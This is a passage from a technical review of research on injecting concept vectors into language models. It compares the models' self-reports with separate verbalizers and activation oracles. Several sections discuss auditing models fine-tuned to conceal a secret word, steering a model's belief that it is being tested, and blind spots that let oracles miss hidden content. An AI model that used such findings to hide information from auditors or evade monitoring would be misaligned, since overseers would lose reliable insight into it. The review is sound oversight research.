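Qwen's default word seems to be "apple". When asked to "Name a word" with nothing injected, it gave "apple" a probability of 97%. Llama gave "apple" only 0.01% on the same prompt, and its top answer was "Cloud", so a general habit of saying "apple" doesn't explain Llama's answers. The injection prompt by itself didn't make "apple" likely in Qwen either.

Lederman and Mahowald also used published word ratings to compare wrong guesses with the injected concepts. Even excluding guesses of "apple", Qwen's wrong guesses were more concrete than the injected concepts (4.06 versus 3.70 on a five-point scale) and more positive. Llama's were also more concrete and more positive, and they were more common words. Both models seem to guess familiar, pleasant objects when they can't identify the concept.

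Lederman and Mahowald argue that a model with some access to the content should make wrong guesses related to the injected concept. Their scoring weakens this argument, because the grader had instructions to be very lenient and to count anything in the same semantic neighborhood as correct, including "hamburger" for "food". Only clearly unrelated guesses could therefore count as wrong. The low rate of correct naming is better evidence, because it stays below 14% even when related guesses count as correct.

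Three further experiments tested whether naming can change while detection stays the same. In one, the researchers replaced the prewritten "Ok." with the injected concept, such as "Bread.", so that the word appeared in the conversation for no obvious reason. At layer 35, this raised Qwen's correct naming from 6% to 24%. The largest increase in detection at any layer was 11 percentage points, so newly detected injections cannot account for the whole gain in naming. In Llama, detection and naming rose by similar amounts at layer 40, by 8 and 9 points. The word alone did not trigger false alarms in either model.

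Another is the experiment, mentioned earlier, in which the injection ended with the user's question. It included only Qwen, and detection hardly changed. From layer 50 onward, however, the model mentioned the concept less often, which suggests that many of its correct names depended on steering during the answer. There was no significant drop at layers 20 to 40, where detection was highest, so naming the concept there did not depend on continued steering. Lederman and Mahowald would answer that an injection can leave traces that influence later words without the model recognizing them as its own state.

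They also measured when the names appeared. They tested only layers 20 to 35, at strengths where the model reported its own injections much more often than it attributed one to another model. Qwen's wrong guesses came about 12 words into the answer on average. Correct names came after about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and 43 words for injections at layer 35. The claim of detection was often clear from the first token. This pattern would be expected if the model detects early that something is wrong, tends to say "apple", and names the concept correctly only after steering has had time to overcome that default. Lindsey's rule about order cannot exclude such cases, because an answer passes if it claims detection at once and names the concept 40 words later.

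Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues found an even wider gap between noticing and naming in a much smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B. It reported an injection in 61% of trials with concept vectors, 9% of trials with random vectors and no control trials, but gave the concept's exact name in only 3% of injection trials. The same injections made it output the concept more often, in 9% of trials, when the prompt asked for the first word that came to mind and did not mention injections.

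Gemma-3-27B did the opposite. It named the concept exactly 3% of the time with the first-word prompt and 31% of the time with the question about injected thoughts. A general tendency to say the concept would not produce such a difference, so steering alone is a poor explanation of Gemma's correct names. But the prompts differ in other ways, and the steered word may simply fit more easily into an answer to the question about thoughts.

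Even Gemma can detect an injection without correctly naming the concept. With a plain gray image and an injection at a suitable layer, such as 33 or 37, the model could sometimes name the concept, but a picture of an unrelated object interfered. At layer 37, such a picture reduced detection from 45% to 15% and detection with correct naming from 35% to 3%, so the share of detections with a correct name fell from about 78% to 18%. At layer 33, the model still detected 45% of injections with an object in view, but it correctly reported both the object and the injected concept in only 9% of trials.

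Some evidence suggests that the mechanism is not purely content-agnostic. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues removed the injection before asking Qwen2.5-Coder-32B to choose the concept from a list. Across their prompts, the model chose "love" in 39% of trials when it had been injected, about eight times as often as when another concept had been. It chose "fear" in only 10% of trials when that was the injected concept, but this was still nearly seven times the rate with other injections. The 99.7% rate for "programming" is less informative because the model also gave that answer in 43% of trials with other concepts.

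The model's choices therefore contain information about which concept was injected, at least for some concepts. Lederman and Mahowald object that an injection might make "love" a more likely choice without the model recognizing an injected thought. The experiment shows that some information about the concept survives, but not how it reaches the answer.

### Two routes inside Gemma

If noticing and naming depend on different parts of the model, damage to one part should affect them unequally. Macar and colleagues looked for such parts in Gemma-3-27B, which has 62 layers, first by comparing injection layers. Detection was highest for injections in the middle layers, while forced identification kept improving as the injection moved toward the late layers. This makes sense if a late injection can still make the model output "bread" but leaves too few layers for the model to notice that something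 is wrong.

The two main parts of each layer are attention heads, which move information between tokens, and an MLP, a small network that transforms the activation at each token separately. Macar and colleagues injected concepts at layer 37 and replaced the output of later parts with their average output from runs without an injection. Doing this to a whole attention layer changed little. Doing it to the MLP at layer 45 reduced detection from 39% to 24%, the largest drop for any part. This MLP was also the only part that noticeably raised detection when they copied its output from a run with an injection into a run without one.

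To see what this MLP does, they used transcoders, separately trained networks that approximate an MLP with many more interpretable features. They ranked the features by how strongly each one pushed the answer toward "No" rather than "Yes", and called the top 200 gate features. In ordinary text, the highest-ranked gate is most active just before an emphatic "no", as in "oh no" or "can't say no". In the experiment, it is most active when nothing has been injected and becomes less active as the injection gets stronger, whether the experimenter adds or subtracts the vector.

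The gates make the model answer "no" by default, and an injection has to suppress them before the model says "yes". Macar and colleagues tested this by keeping the injection but resetting the gates to their levels without it. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Forced identification, where the model has to name the concept, fell much less, from 57.7% to 46.2%.

In the reverse test, the researchers copied the gates' lower levels into runs with nothing injected, and the model claimed to detect a thought in up to 25% of trials. Changing the gates was thus enough to produce the claim. The 200 features that pushed most strongly toward "Yes" had no measurable effect on detection. A report of an injection therefore seems to depend on weakening the default "no", not on activating a particular "yes" feature.

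According to Macar and colleagues, an injection affects the gates through features they call evidence carriers, which become more active as the injection gets stronger and suppress the gates. The carriers are most concentrated at layer 38, immediately after the injection, whereas the gates lie in layers 45 to 61. Some carriers are specific to a topic, such as a feature for geological terms that responds to "granite". Others respond to interjections and changes of subject in informal text.

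For one gate, the researchers removed the carriers' response to the injection in six example concepts. The gate's activity roughly doubled, which confirms that the carriers normally suppress it. The complete sequence appears to be:

1. The injected vector activates many evidence carriers.
2. Together, the carriers suppress the gates.
3. With the gates suppressed, the default "no" weakens and the model can report an injection.

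No small group of carriers is essential. Removing the response of about 441,000 of them reduced detection from 39% to 14%, and resetting fewer than 200 gates reduced it further. Removing the carriers' response also reduced forced identification from 58% to 38%, considerably more than resetting the gates did. The carriers thus seem to contain information about the concept as well as evidence that something is unusual. Noticing and naming share part of the early route and separate later, which is why Macar and colleagues describe the mechanisms as largely distinct, with a weak overlap.

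This also means that detection is "content-agnostic" only in a limited sense. Gemma detects garlic every time and never detects pillows, so detection depends on which concept the experimenter injects. But the gates combine evidence from many carriers into a single decision, and the resulting "yes" does not necessarily indicate that the concept was garlic.

The account comes mostly from one model, and it relies on a transcoder's approximation of that model and on another language model's grading. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, object to both methods and designed a task that needs neither. The prompt contains ten labeled tokens, the experimenter injects a vector at one of them or at none, and the model has to answer with that token's label or "none". The researchers score the answer from the probabilities of the first output token.

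Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters chose the right token in 44% to 66% of injection trials on average, compared with 10% for random guessing. These rates are for concepts that the models had located well in earlier trials, so they would probably do worse on other concepts. Zou and colleagues then found that resetting a group of 32 attention heads in the middle layers, called "gate heads", to their no-injection outputs made the model answer "none" more often. One or two "router heads" in a later layer influenced which token it chose. When the researchers combined the gate heads' outputs from an injection at one token with the router heads' outputs from an injection at another, the model usually chose the token from the router heads' trial.

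These results support a division between reporting that something happened and reporting more about it, though here the added detail is the injection's location, not its meaning. They also differ from Macar and colleagues' finding that no single attention head matters much in Gemma. The tasks may explain the difference, because finding the right token requires attention to move information between positions. Zou and colleagues also searched for groups of heads that work together, which can matter even if each head has little effect alone.

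### What each score can validate

A detection rate well above the false alarm rate is evidence that the model's answer depends on the injection. Such detection could help warn that someone has tampered with a model's activations. It does not validate the model's descriptions of those activations, because a model that answered "yes, apple" to every injection would have a perfect detection rate. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) raises the question of whether even accurate detection means that the model represents its own state, or that it reacts to an irregular activation and then reports the irregularity.

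Forced identification is better suited to testing whether information about the concept can reach the output. It provides little evidence about whether the model would volunteer that information, or whether it can tell an injected concept from a word that steering has made likely. Macar and colleagues note that adding a "bread" direction in a late layer would make a model say "bread". A high score from late-layer injection may reflect the short path from the injection to the next word.

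An auditor wants a model's self-report to be unforced and correct, and joint success comes closest to measuring that. But Lederman and Mahowald's results suggest that a model can genuinely detect an injection and then get the concept's name from steering. A low score is also ambiguous. Model B in the table fails 80% of the time but can name most of the concepts, so an auditor who used joint success alone would conclude that the information was missing when the model was mainly failing to report it.

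A separate verbalizer describes every activation it receives and usually has no opportunity to answer that nothing unusual is there, so its hit rate is closer to a forced-identification rate than to a joint-success rate. Opus 4.1 scored 20% on a task that also required it to decide whether an injection had occurred. The natural language autoencoder in the LessWrong experiment named 46% of injected concepts without having to make that decision, so the higher figure does not show that it reads activations better.

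## Testing a separate verbalizer

Researchers use known concepts to test verbalizers in two ways. In the first, they inject the concept vector into the tested model while it reads a text, let the remaining layers run, and give the verbalizer an activation from this altered run. In the second, they give the verbalizer the concept vector directly, without running the tested model.

The first design is closer to a real audit because the concept is mixed with everything else the model has computed about the text. But a miss can have two causes. The layers after the injection may have transformed or masked the concept, or the verbalizer may have failed to pick it up. Using a bare vector rules out the first cause but is less realistic, because the verbalizer has no other content to describe.

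Running both designs on the same concepts would help separate the causes. If a verbalizer names the bare "bread" vector but misses bread in the altered activation, the concept probably got lost in the tested model or among the other content. If it misses both, it probably cannot read that direction.

### Injection strength and feed strength

The injection strength α determines how much of the concept the experimenter adds to the tested model's activation. A second number, the feed strength s, determines how large a copy of the result enters the verbalizer. For activation oracles, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, include it in the input formula given earlier:

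r′ = r + s · ‖r‖ · h′ / ‖h′‖

where h′ is the activation from the tested model and r is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder token. Karvonen and colleagues used s = 1. The rescaling lets their oracles also accept differences between activations and sparse-autoencoder directions, whose lengths vary widely, without separate tuning for each.

Because the formula divides h′ by its own length, the injection strength affects the oracle's input only by changing the direction of h′. In the earlier four-number example, injecting "bread" at α = 0.5 changed the activation from (2, −1, 0, 1) to (2, 0.5, 0, 3) and raised its cosine similarity to the bread direction from 0.08 to 0.74. Doubling the feed strength s would double the size of the copy but leave the similarity at 0.74. A higher feed strength therefore cannot strengthen a faint concept relative to the rest of the activation.

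If the concept vector is perpendicular to the original activation, and α gives its length relative to that activation, the similarity immediately after the injection is

α / √(1 + α²)

This is 0.10 at α = 0.1, 0.71 at α = 1 and 0.89 at α = 2. Only an infinitely strong injection would reach 1, which is the value for a bare vector at any feed strength.

For natural language autoencoders, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead set the feed strength by rescaling every activation to length 1 and multiplying it by a fixed constant. The resulting vector replaces a token's embedding, the vector that represents the token before the first layer. For open models, a constant near the 75th percentile of activation lengths at the layer under study works well. This is much larger than the length of a typical embedding. They suspect that a large vector passes through the verbalizer's early layers with little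 change and reaches the layers that can interpret it.

The verbalizer is noticeably sensitive to this constant, so an experimenter who changed it along with α could not tell which change caused a miss. Torrielli and colleagues varied only the feed strength, s. They gave four oracles activations from models that conceal a secret word, at five values of s from 0.5 to 1.5, and checked how often each oracle repeated the same answer. On three oracles, a random correct answer was more stable than a random wrong one 68% to 76% of the time, counting ties as half. On the fourth, Gemma-2-9B, the figure was 50%, so stability did not help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

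### The steering-sensitivity test

Bazzani and Mossing used the first design to measure what they call steering sensitivity. The tested model was Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers. They adapted 58 candidate concepts from Lindsey's list, dropped "xylophones" after the check described earlier, and had the model read 48 randomly chosen educational web pages. At layer 12, they added the concept vector to every token at a strength of 1, which makes it as long as a typical activation. Of the layers they tried, they chose this one because steering there was the most coherent and effective. The rest of the model then ran as usual, and a verbalizer trained only on layer 24 described the resulting activations.

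Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether each description referred to the concept or drifted toward it, the same question used in the earlier check of the vectors. Sonnet 4.6 refused to judge about 4% of the descriptions, so a newer model, Sonnet 5.5, judged those. The final score is the share of descriptions in which the judge found the concept, averaged over concepts and documents.

Because the question is the same, a concept has to meet the same standard in the description as in the model's own text. The standard is fairly lenient. If a description of a web page about volcanoes turned to ovens and dough, it could count as a hit for "bread" without using the word.

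The injected vector is also large. By the formula above, a perpendicular vector at α = 1 has a similarity of 0.71 to the altered activation and accounts for half of its squared length. A high score at this strength is evidence that a verbalizer reports concepts that dominate the activation, but much weaker evidence that it reports faint ones.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried weaker injections in Claude Opus 4.6. To represent the belief that the model is being tested, they subtracted the activations on an ordinary prompt from those on a matched prompt that announced a test. They added the resulting vectors at every layer, with a length 0.1 times that of the average activation at the middle layer, and subtracted them in other runs. The verbalizer then described fifty tokens from each transcript, and one description suggesting awareness of a test was enough to flag the transcript.

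In all six evaluations, the verbalizer flagged more transcripts when the vectors were added and fewer when they were subtracted. This held even for MMLU and GPQA Diamond, two knowledge tests on which the model never wrote that it suspected a test, so the verbalizer cannot simply have repeated such a statement there. The total dose was larger than 0.1 suggests, because the additions accumulate from layer to layer. The experiment has a known answer only for the direction of the change, not for how many transcripts the verbalizer should have flagged at a given strength.

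### Reading other layers and longer stretches

Bazzani and Mossing's baseline verbalizer named the injected concept more reliably from activations at layer 12 or 18 than at layer 24, even though they had trained it only on layer 24. At layer 12, the activation is the original activation plus the concept vector. By layer 24, the model has added much more to the residual stream and may have turned "bread" into something else, such as a plan to mention a bakery. The baseline's score therefore depends on both how well the verbalizer reads activations and how much of the concept survives until layer 24.

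Bazzani and Mossing trained a version of the verbalizer that receives 28 activations at once, from layers 8 to 35, though its reconstructor still rebuilds only layer 24. This multilayer verbalizer was more sensitive to steering, but they note that this is expected because its input includes the injection layer. Six models that conceal a secret word provide better evidence, because no experimenter chose the layer where the word would be easiest to read. The baseline found the word more often in earlier layers, and the multilayer version also recovered it more often.

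Torrielli and colleagues found that the best layer for reading a secret word depends heavily on the model being tested. In Qwen3.6-27B, which has 64 layers, their oracle could read the word at layers from about 37 to 58, and before layer 28 it did no better than guessing. Its accuracy was 6% halfway through the model and 41% three quarters of the way through. In Gemma-2-9B, the readable layers were all in the first half. An auditor who reused one model's layer setting on the other could easily conclude, wrongly, that there was no secret.

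Describing every token of a long transcript is expensive, so Bazzani and Mossing also tested averages over several tokens. They first scale each activation to length 1:

h̄ = (1/w) · Σ hᵢ / ‖hᵢ‖

where w is the number of tokens. Suppose that an injection at α = 2 affects only one of these tokens, and that the activations are otherwise unrelated. The concept's part of the average shrinks in proportion to 1/w. The average itself also gets shorter, but only in proportion to 1/√w, because unrelated directions partly cancel. The similarity between the average and the concept vector therefore falls from 0.89 for one token to 0.22 for 16 tokens and 0.06 for 256. Real activations have a large component in common, which does not cancel, so the drop can be steeper. On the other hand, later tokens may pick up the concept through attention.

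Averaging instead makes a concept that is present at every token easier to find, because the concept's part of the average keeps its size while the unrelated content cancels. Bazzani and Mossing's experiments showed both patterns. Descriptions mentioned a secret word mostly at the start of the model's reply, so wider averages made it harder to find. But when Qwen3-8B invented a fact after a tool failed, signs of the invention appeared throughout the invented passage, and averaging helped until the window became wider than the passage.

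They injected at a single token when testing averages because injecting at every token would have made averaging look harmless. In this harder test, a verbalizer trained partly on averages of 4 to 256 tokens was more sensitive to wide windows than one trained only on single tokens.

### When better descriptions mean a lower score

Training against false claims increased the share of checkable claims that were correct, but it reduced steering sensitivity, the only score that clearly got worse. After 500 iterations of reinforcement learning, Bazzani and Mossing ran another 50 with the judge mentioned earlier, Claude Opus 4.8, which rewarded true claims and penalized false ones. The judge saw the text before the token, four continuations the model might write, and the verbalizer's descriptions. Claims it could not check did not affect the score.

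One likely reason is that the judge penalizes mentions that the injection test rewards. If the document is about volcanoes and the description mentions bread, the judge counts bread as an invented detail, even when it is the injected concept and therefore the correct answer in the injection test. A verbalizer that learns to say only what the text supports will tend to omit concepts that are in the activation but that the text does not explain. Auditors care most about these concepts, so accuracy on checkable claims is not enough to evaluate a verbalizer.

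The penalty can also make descriptions vague. In an earlier attempt, Bazzani and Mossing applied it throughout training. For a passage about a Korean language program, the baseline wrongly named Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the supervised verbalizer described an "academic event or presentation announcement involving Korean language or cultural participation". The supervised description contains fewer errors, but a verbalizer that writes this way is also less likely to name a specific injected concept. The short final phase largely avoided this problem, as the score on Opus 4.8's vagueness scale rose only from 3.2 to 3.6.

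Longer ordinary training had a different effect, raising some scores and lowering others. Bazzani and Mossing tracked scores over 500 iterations, averaged over four training recipes with three runs each. Every score rose sharply in the first 100 iterations. Steering sensitivity and the recovery of secret words then kept rising for most of the run, and reconstruction improved throughout, but two other scores fell. One measured whether descriptions reveal the historical period of a book excerpt, which is information that Qwen3-8B has but reports poorly when asked. The other measured whether descriptions mention a plausible method for a math problem that the model had answered without writing out its reasoning.

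Bazzani and Mossing suggest that information that helps more with reconstruction displaces information that helps little. An injected concept is an extreme example of the more helpful kind. At α = 1, it can account for half of the activation's squared length, at least at the injection layer, so a description that omits it can't lead to a good reconstruction. A book's period probably accounts for far less. The training data contained no injections, but the reward taught the verbalizer to mention whatever makes up a large part of an activation, which includes a strong injection.

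As a result, steering sensitivity is a poor guide to when to stop training. Choosing the version with the highest score would probably mean picking a late one that has lost some ability to report a book's period. Two other auditing scores, for guessing a blogger's age and for recognizing that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, barely changed after the first 100 iterations, possibly because the activations contain little more to report.

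### A faint pirate and harder questions

Jakkli and colleagues used the first design to find out how faint a concept an activation oracle can detect. They steered a model with a "pirate" vector at strengths from 0 to 1 and asked the oracle five questions at each strength, including "Is the model behaving strangely?" and "What is the model thinking about?" At 0.15, the model's text was almost the same as without steering, and a language model that read only the text detected no change, but the oracle did. By 0.5, the text was entirely pirate speech. At 1, the model wrote only a string of fours, and the oracle returned empty answers.

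The result at 0.15 is impressive because the text did not reveal the concept, so text inversion cannot explain it. But it covers only one concept, probably an easy one, since the oracles' training conversations included personas such as a pirate. The published abstract of *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* also lists detecting subtle steering among the settings close to the oracles' training.

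The same oracles did badly on tasks where nearby text could not help them. Jakkli and colleagues had a model answer arithmetic problems without written reasoning, then asked the oracle to predict the answer. It kept replying "10" and "12", whether the correct answer was 138 or −8,369. In another task, a user's stated preference had changed the model's answer, but the model's reasoning never mentioned the user. With activations from the whole response, the oracle ranked an influenced answer above an uninfluenced one only 60% of the time (chance is 50%). A simple classifier trained on the same activations reached 77%, although this is probably too high because the researchers tested it on its own training data. The oracle also failed on a third such task, the puzzle with a missing fact described earlier.

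The oracle did somewhat better at explaining why a reasoning model was about to abandon a line of thought. About 10% of its answers were correct and specific, and about 5% remained after the researchers removed cases that a model could solve from the preceding text alone. They then edited the earlier reasoning in 15 cases so that the model would change course for a different reason. Whenever the oracle updated its answer correctly, it was repeating a keyword from just before the tokens it had received.

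The arithmetic answer may not have been present in a readable form at the tokens the oracle received, in which case no reader could have reported it. With an injected vector, the experimenter knows that there was something to find. Still, the difference between the pirate test and the other tasks suggests that an oracle can read an added direction and yet be unable to report much of what the model computes on its own.

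An oracle can also give a wrong free-text answer despite having received the relevant information. Torrielli and colleagues compared free answers with a forced choice between 20 possible secret words, where chance accuracy was 5%. Across four oracles, accuracy was between 22% and 43% for free answers and between 53% and 65% for the forced choice. Nearly all wrong free answers contained none of the 20 words. Instead, the oracles wrote "secret" or "password", often copying the word from the question. In these cases, they still picked the right word 32% to 48% of the time in the forced choice. As with forced identification in self-reports, forced-choice accuracy measures what information gets through, while free-answer accuracy measures what the oracle says without a list.

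### Blind spots that training creates

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training an oracle on the model it will audit can make it worse at finding what the auditor is looking for. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The five secret words were "leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" and "book". They then trained one oracle on activations from the original model and others on activations from each fine-tuned copy, using the same training questions and answers for all oracles.

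For copies that had trained only on the secret-word game and gave hints willingly, the results were:

| Oracle trained on activations from | Names the exact word | Names the word or something close |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A copy with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
| A copy with the same secret word | 35% | 51% |

Some of the loss is general, since oracles trained on copies with a different word also did worse than the original oracle. But the drop was larger for oracles trained on copies with the same word. Bersia and Gaintseva confirmed this with models that concealed both "leaf" and "moon". The "leaf" oracle gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the "moon" oracle did the reverse.

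The oracle appears to represent the word internally but fail to output it. A simple classifier could identify the word from the oracle's own activations at layer 33 far more often than the 20% expected by chance. When Bersia and Gaintseva removed the effect of the oracle's fine-tuning from layers 18 to 23, the probability of the right word recovered more than when they did this for any other group of layers. The classifier is weaker evidence than the layer experiment, because it might be detecting which fine-tuned copy the activations came from rather than the meaning of the word.

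Bersia and Gaintseva do not identify the exact mechanism. Plausibly, the oracle learned to ignore "leaf" because it was present in all of that oracle's training activations but irrelevant to the training answers. The study covers only one base model and five words, and the fine-tuned copies that refused to give hints showed smaller differences.

Injection tests could reveal such a blind spot only if they include the affected concept and the experimenter checks each concept's score separately. If a verbalizer scored 80% on each of 58 concepts and then lost one of them completely, its average would fall only to 78.6%.

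### Bare vectors from a dictionary

*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies the second design in its plainest form, to sparse-autoencoder features. Meng and colleagues give a Gemma 3 model a fixed prompt, add one feature's direction to its activations over part of that prompt, and train the layers after the injection to write a short explanation of the feature. The training explanations come from Neuronpedia, a public website where language models have labeled features based on the passages that most activate each one. Meng and colleagues kept only the labels that another model judged coherent, specific and well supported.

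They tested the verbalizer on features it had not seen in training. A judge compared each explanation with the feature's Neuronpedia label, and the score is the percentage of explanations that agreed with the label. The feed strength in the table is the length of the added vector relative to the average activation it is added to. All figures are for the 27-billion-parameter model at layer 16.

| Verbalizer and feed strength | Random features, standard labels | Random features, stricter labels | Features early in the dictionary, stricter labels |
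|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 1.6 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Trained, 0.01 | 18.9 | 16.2 | 44.5 |
| Trained, 0.1 | 50.6 | 54.2 | 78.5 |
| Trained, 0.2 (default) | 52.3 | 56.1 | 80.5 |
| Trained, 1.0 | 52.7 | 53.4 | 80.5 |

Above a feed strength of about 0.1, the results hardly change. This is expected because enlarging a bare vector adds no information, so it only has to be large enough for the verbalizer to detect. The untrained model's low scores suggest that Gemma needs training before it can describe an isolated direction, though 1,500 examples were enough to reach scores of 36% to 74%. The early features, which the dictionary's training prioritizes, were consistently the easiest.

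Agreement was lower for smaller models and for later layers. With 12,000 training examples for each layer, the 27-billion-parameter model scored 48% on random features with standard labels at layer 16 but 25% at layer 53. Agreement may be lower at later layers partly because fewer layers remain to turn the vector into words. But each layer also has its own dictionary of features, so the two sets of features may not be equally difficult.

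Meng and colleagues warn that a verbalizer can agree with a feature's label without being correct. The labels are guesses from example passages, and the verbalizer was trained on labels of the same kind, so it can score well by repeating their mistakes. It can also score poorly when its description is more accurate than the label. One feature was labeled "lasting, enduring, eternal states", but the verbalizer wrote "forever". The passages supported the verbalizer, since the feature was always most active on the word "forever". *SAEExplainer* (2026), a similar method, relies less on labels by also training on how well candidate explanations fit the feature's measured activity.

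Combining two directions tests the verbalizer on inputs that have no label of their own. Meng and colleagues added pairs of features, each at half the usual strength. For "exhaustion and fatigue" with "deadlines and timeframes", the verbalizer produced "deadlines and exhaustion", and for a love feature with a coffee feature, it produced "love of coffee". These are selected examples without a success rate, but they suggest that the verbalizer does more than look up a stored explanation for each direction.

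The results were stranger when Meng and colleagues subtracted a feature's direction instead of adding it. The verbalizer's description changed from "lessons learned" to "lesson plan" for one feature, and from "recent events" to "dates and years" for another. They take these related answers as evidence that the verbalizer responds to the direction's sign. In a known-answer test, however, a verbalizer that mentions lessons when the experimenter has subtracted "lessons" may be reporting the direction's topic without indicating whether the concept is present or absent.

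### Word arithmetic

Natural language autoencoders handled subtraction better in a larger experiment. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, built vectors from word analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen":

v = h(king) + h(woman) − h(man)

If activations behave like word meanings in this respect, a description of v should mention "queen", a word the tested model never read. The researchers built 30,176 combinations from 573 word pairs in a standard collection that covers capitals, currencies, past tenses and other relations. They scaled each resulting vector to a fixed length and gave it to the released autoencoders for four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. A hit required the exact target word, so "dancer" did not count for "dance".

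With activations taken at the word itself, 80% to 87% of descriptions named the target. The added word in the position of "king" appeared in 27% to 34% of descriptions, and the one in the position of "woman" appeared in 45% to 78%. The subtracted word almost never appeared, although it is closely related to one of the added words, so these verbalizers responded to whether a word was added or subtracted.

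A verbalizer could also reach "queen" by recognizing "woman" or "king" and guessing from there. Blasi Núñez and colleagues looked at descriptions that mentioned neither added word and found the target even more often, in 91% to 95% of them. They also selected analogies in which the activation for the word in the position of "woman" never produced the target on its own, and the combined vector still produced it in 77% to 82% of descriptions. Guessing from an input word that appears in the description therefore explains few of the hits, although a verbalizer could still make such an association without writing the word.

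The hit rate depended heavily on the token position. At the token that opens the assistant's turn, it fell to 54% for Qwen2.5-7B, and at the token that names the next speaker in the chat, no model's descriptions mentioned any of the four words. For Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model, the target reappeared in 87% of descriptions at the final line break before the answer.

These hit rates may not carry over to the concept vectors used in most injection experiments. All activations at a given layer share a large component. Adding two activations and subtracting one leaves one copy of this component, so an analogy vector still resembles an ordinary activation. Lindsey's recipe subtracts an average from a single activation, which removes almost all of the shared component. Blasi Núñez and colleagues expect such differences to be out of distribution for an autoencoder trained only on whole activations.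 If they are right, a verbalizer might fail to name a "bread" vector on its own but still identify bread after that vector is injected into a normal run.

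## How the hit rate changes with strength and layer

In a known-answer test, a dose-response curve plots an outcome, usually the hit rate, against the dose, which is the injection strength α. Trials at α = 0 are the controls, so a curve of how often the model claims an injection starts at the false alarm rate. If the claims depend on the injection, the curve has to move away from that rate as α grows.

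In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Gemma-3-27B's hit rate rose with injection strength in the version trained as an assistant but stayed flat in the base version. The assistant version claimed no injections in control trials, and it reported 10.8% of injections at strength 2 and about 38% at strength 4. The base version claimed an injection in 42.3% of control trials and in roughly 40% of trials at strengths up to 4. Although the base version claimed far more injections at strength 2, its claims were unrelated to strength.

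### Silence, success and decline

In self-reports, the hit rate usually rises and then falls as strength increases. Lindsey tried strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8 on Claude models. At low strengths, the models typically denied that a concept had been injected. Strengths 2 and 4 worked best, and at higher strengths the injected concept increasingly dominated the answer or made it incoherent. Because each strength is double the one before, these results show only roughly where the peak is. Opus 4.1 did about equally well at 2 and 4, so its best strength may well have been 3, which Lindsey did not try.

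An injection can shift a model a long way toward "yes" even when the model still answers "no". Lederman and Mahowald examined trials in which Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B coherently denied an injection. They applied each model's final word-prediction step to its intermediate activations, a technique called the logit lens, to measure how strongly each layer favored "yes" over "no". In the middle layers, the ratio of "yes" to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than in control trials, but the last layers pushed it back down. Shifts that don't change the answer are one reason why a hit-rate curve can stay at zero and then rise steeply.

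The vision-language experiments on Gemma had a similarly narrow working range. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues tried seven layers and five strengths, set as fractions of the activation vector's length. The model usually missed injections at 0.1 and did best at 0.2. Strengths of 0.4 or more could stop it from answering in the required format.

The hit rate also fell because, as the injection got stronger, Gemma increasingly reported the concept as an object in the image, although the image was plain gray. At layer 37, it did so in 0% of trials at strength 0.1, 23% at 0.2 and 51% at 0.4. These answers name the right concept but count as failures under the scoring rule because they give the wrong source. If answers only had to name the concept, the hit rate would start to fall at a higher strength.

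Opus 4.1 reported concept vectors at strength 2, but it began to report random directions only when they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and then in only 9 of 100 trials. The size of the disturbance alone therefore does not explain the reports at strength 2.

### Why the layer matters

An injected vector can affect only later computation. For the model to report an injection, some of the remaining layers must detect the change and others must turn it into an answer. In Gemma, an injection at layer 37 comes just before the evidence carriers and gates described earlier, while one at layer 50 would come after many of them.

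A late injection also influences the next word more directly. Lindsey found that injections beyond the best layer sometimes made Opus 4.1 mention the concept without recognizing an injected thought. In Lederman and Mahowald's sweep, Qwen, which has 94 layers, reported 54% of injections at layer 30 but under 4% at layer 80. Correct naming declined later, peaking at 14% at layer 70 before falling to 1.3% at layer 80. A name counts as correct only if the model also claims an injection, so the naming rate cannot exceed the reporting rate.

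In the comparison of the main sweeps below, the figures for Qwen3-235B and Llama are averages over strengths, and the others come from the best single setting.

| Study | Model | Strengths tried | Best layer and strength | Result there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | 1, 2, 4, 8 | About two thirds through, at 2 or 4 | About 20% detected and named |
| Macar and colleagues | Gemma-3-27B | 1, 2, 4, 8 | Layer 37 of 62, at 4 | 38% detected |
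| Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues | Gemma-3-27B with a gray image | Five relative strengths | Layer 37 of 62, at 0.2 | 38% detected and named |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B | 3.5 to 6 | Layer 30 for detection, 70 for naming | 54% detected, 14% named |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1 405B | 7 to 10 | Layer 30 of 126 for both | 32% detected, 13% named |

The best layer for injection varies by model and by task. Detection peaked about a third of the way through Qwen and a quarter of the way through Llama, much earlier than in Claude or Gemma. When Lindsey tested whether an injection would make Opus 4.1 accept an out-of-place word as its own, the best layer was earlier than for detection.

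Early injections fail even though many layers remain to process them. They may fail partly because raw concept vectors from early layers are small compared with the activation, but the layer still mattered when Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues scaled each injection to the activation. Of the 50 concepts in their sweep, Gemma detected and named none at layer 21, 16% at layer 29 and 38% at layer 37.

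The hit rate may change with layer partly because the vectors change too. Lindsey took each vector from the layer where he injected it, so moving to another layer changed both the vector and the computation that followed. He notes that the best layer reflects both where the model represents concepts and how it processes them. When Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues injected vectors into Gemma's answer at layer 29, those made from text and those made from pictures gave similar results. At layer 37, the text vectors succeeded in 34.7% of trials and the picture vectors in 4.7%, so the hit rate rose steeply between those layers only for the text vectors.

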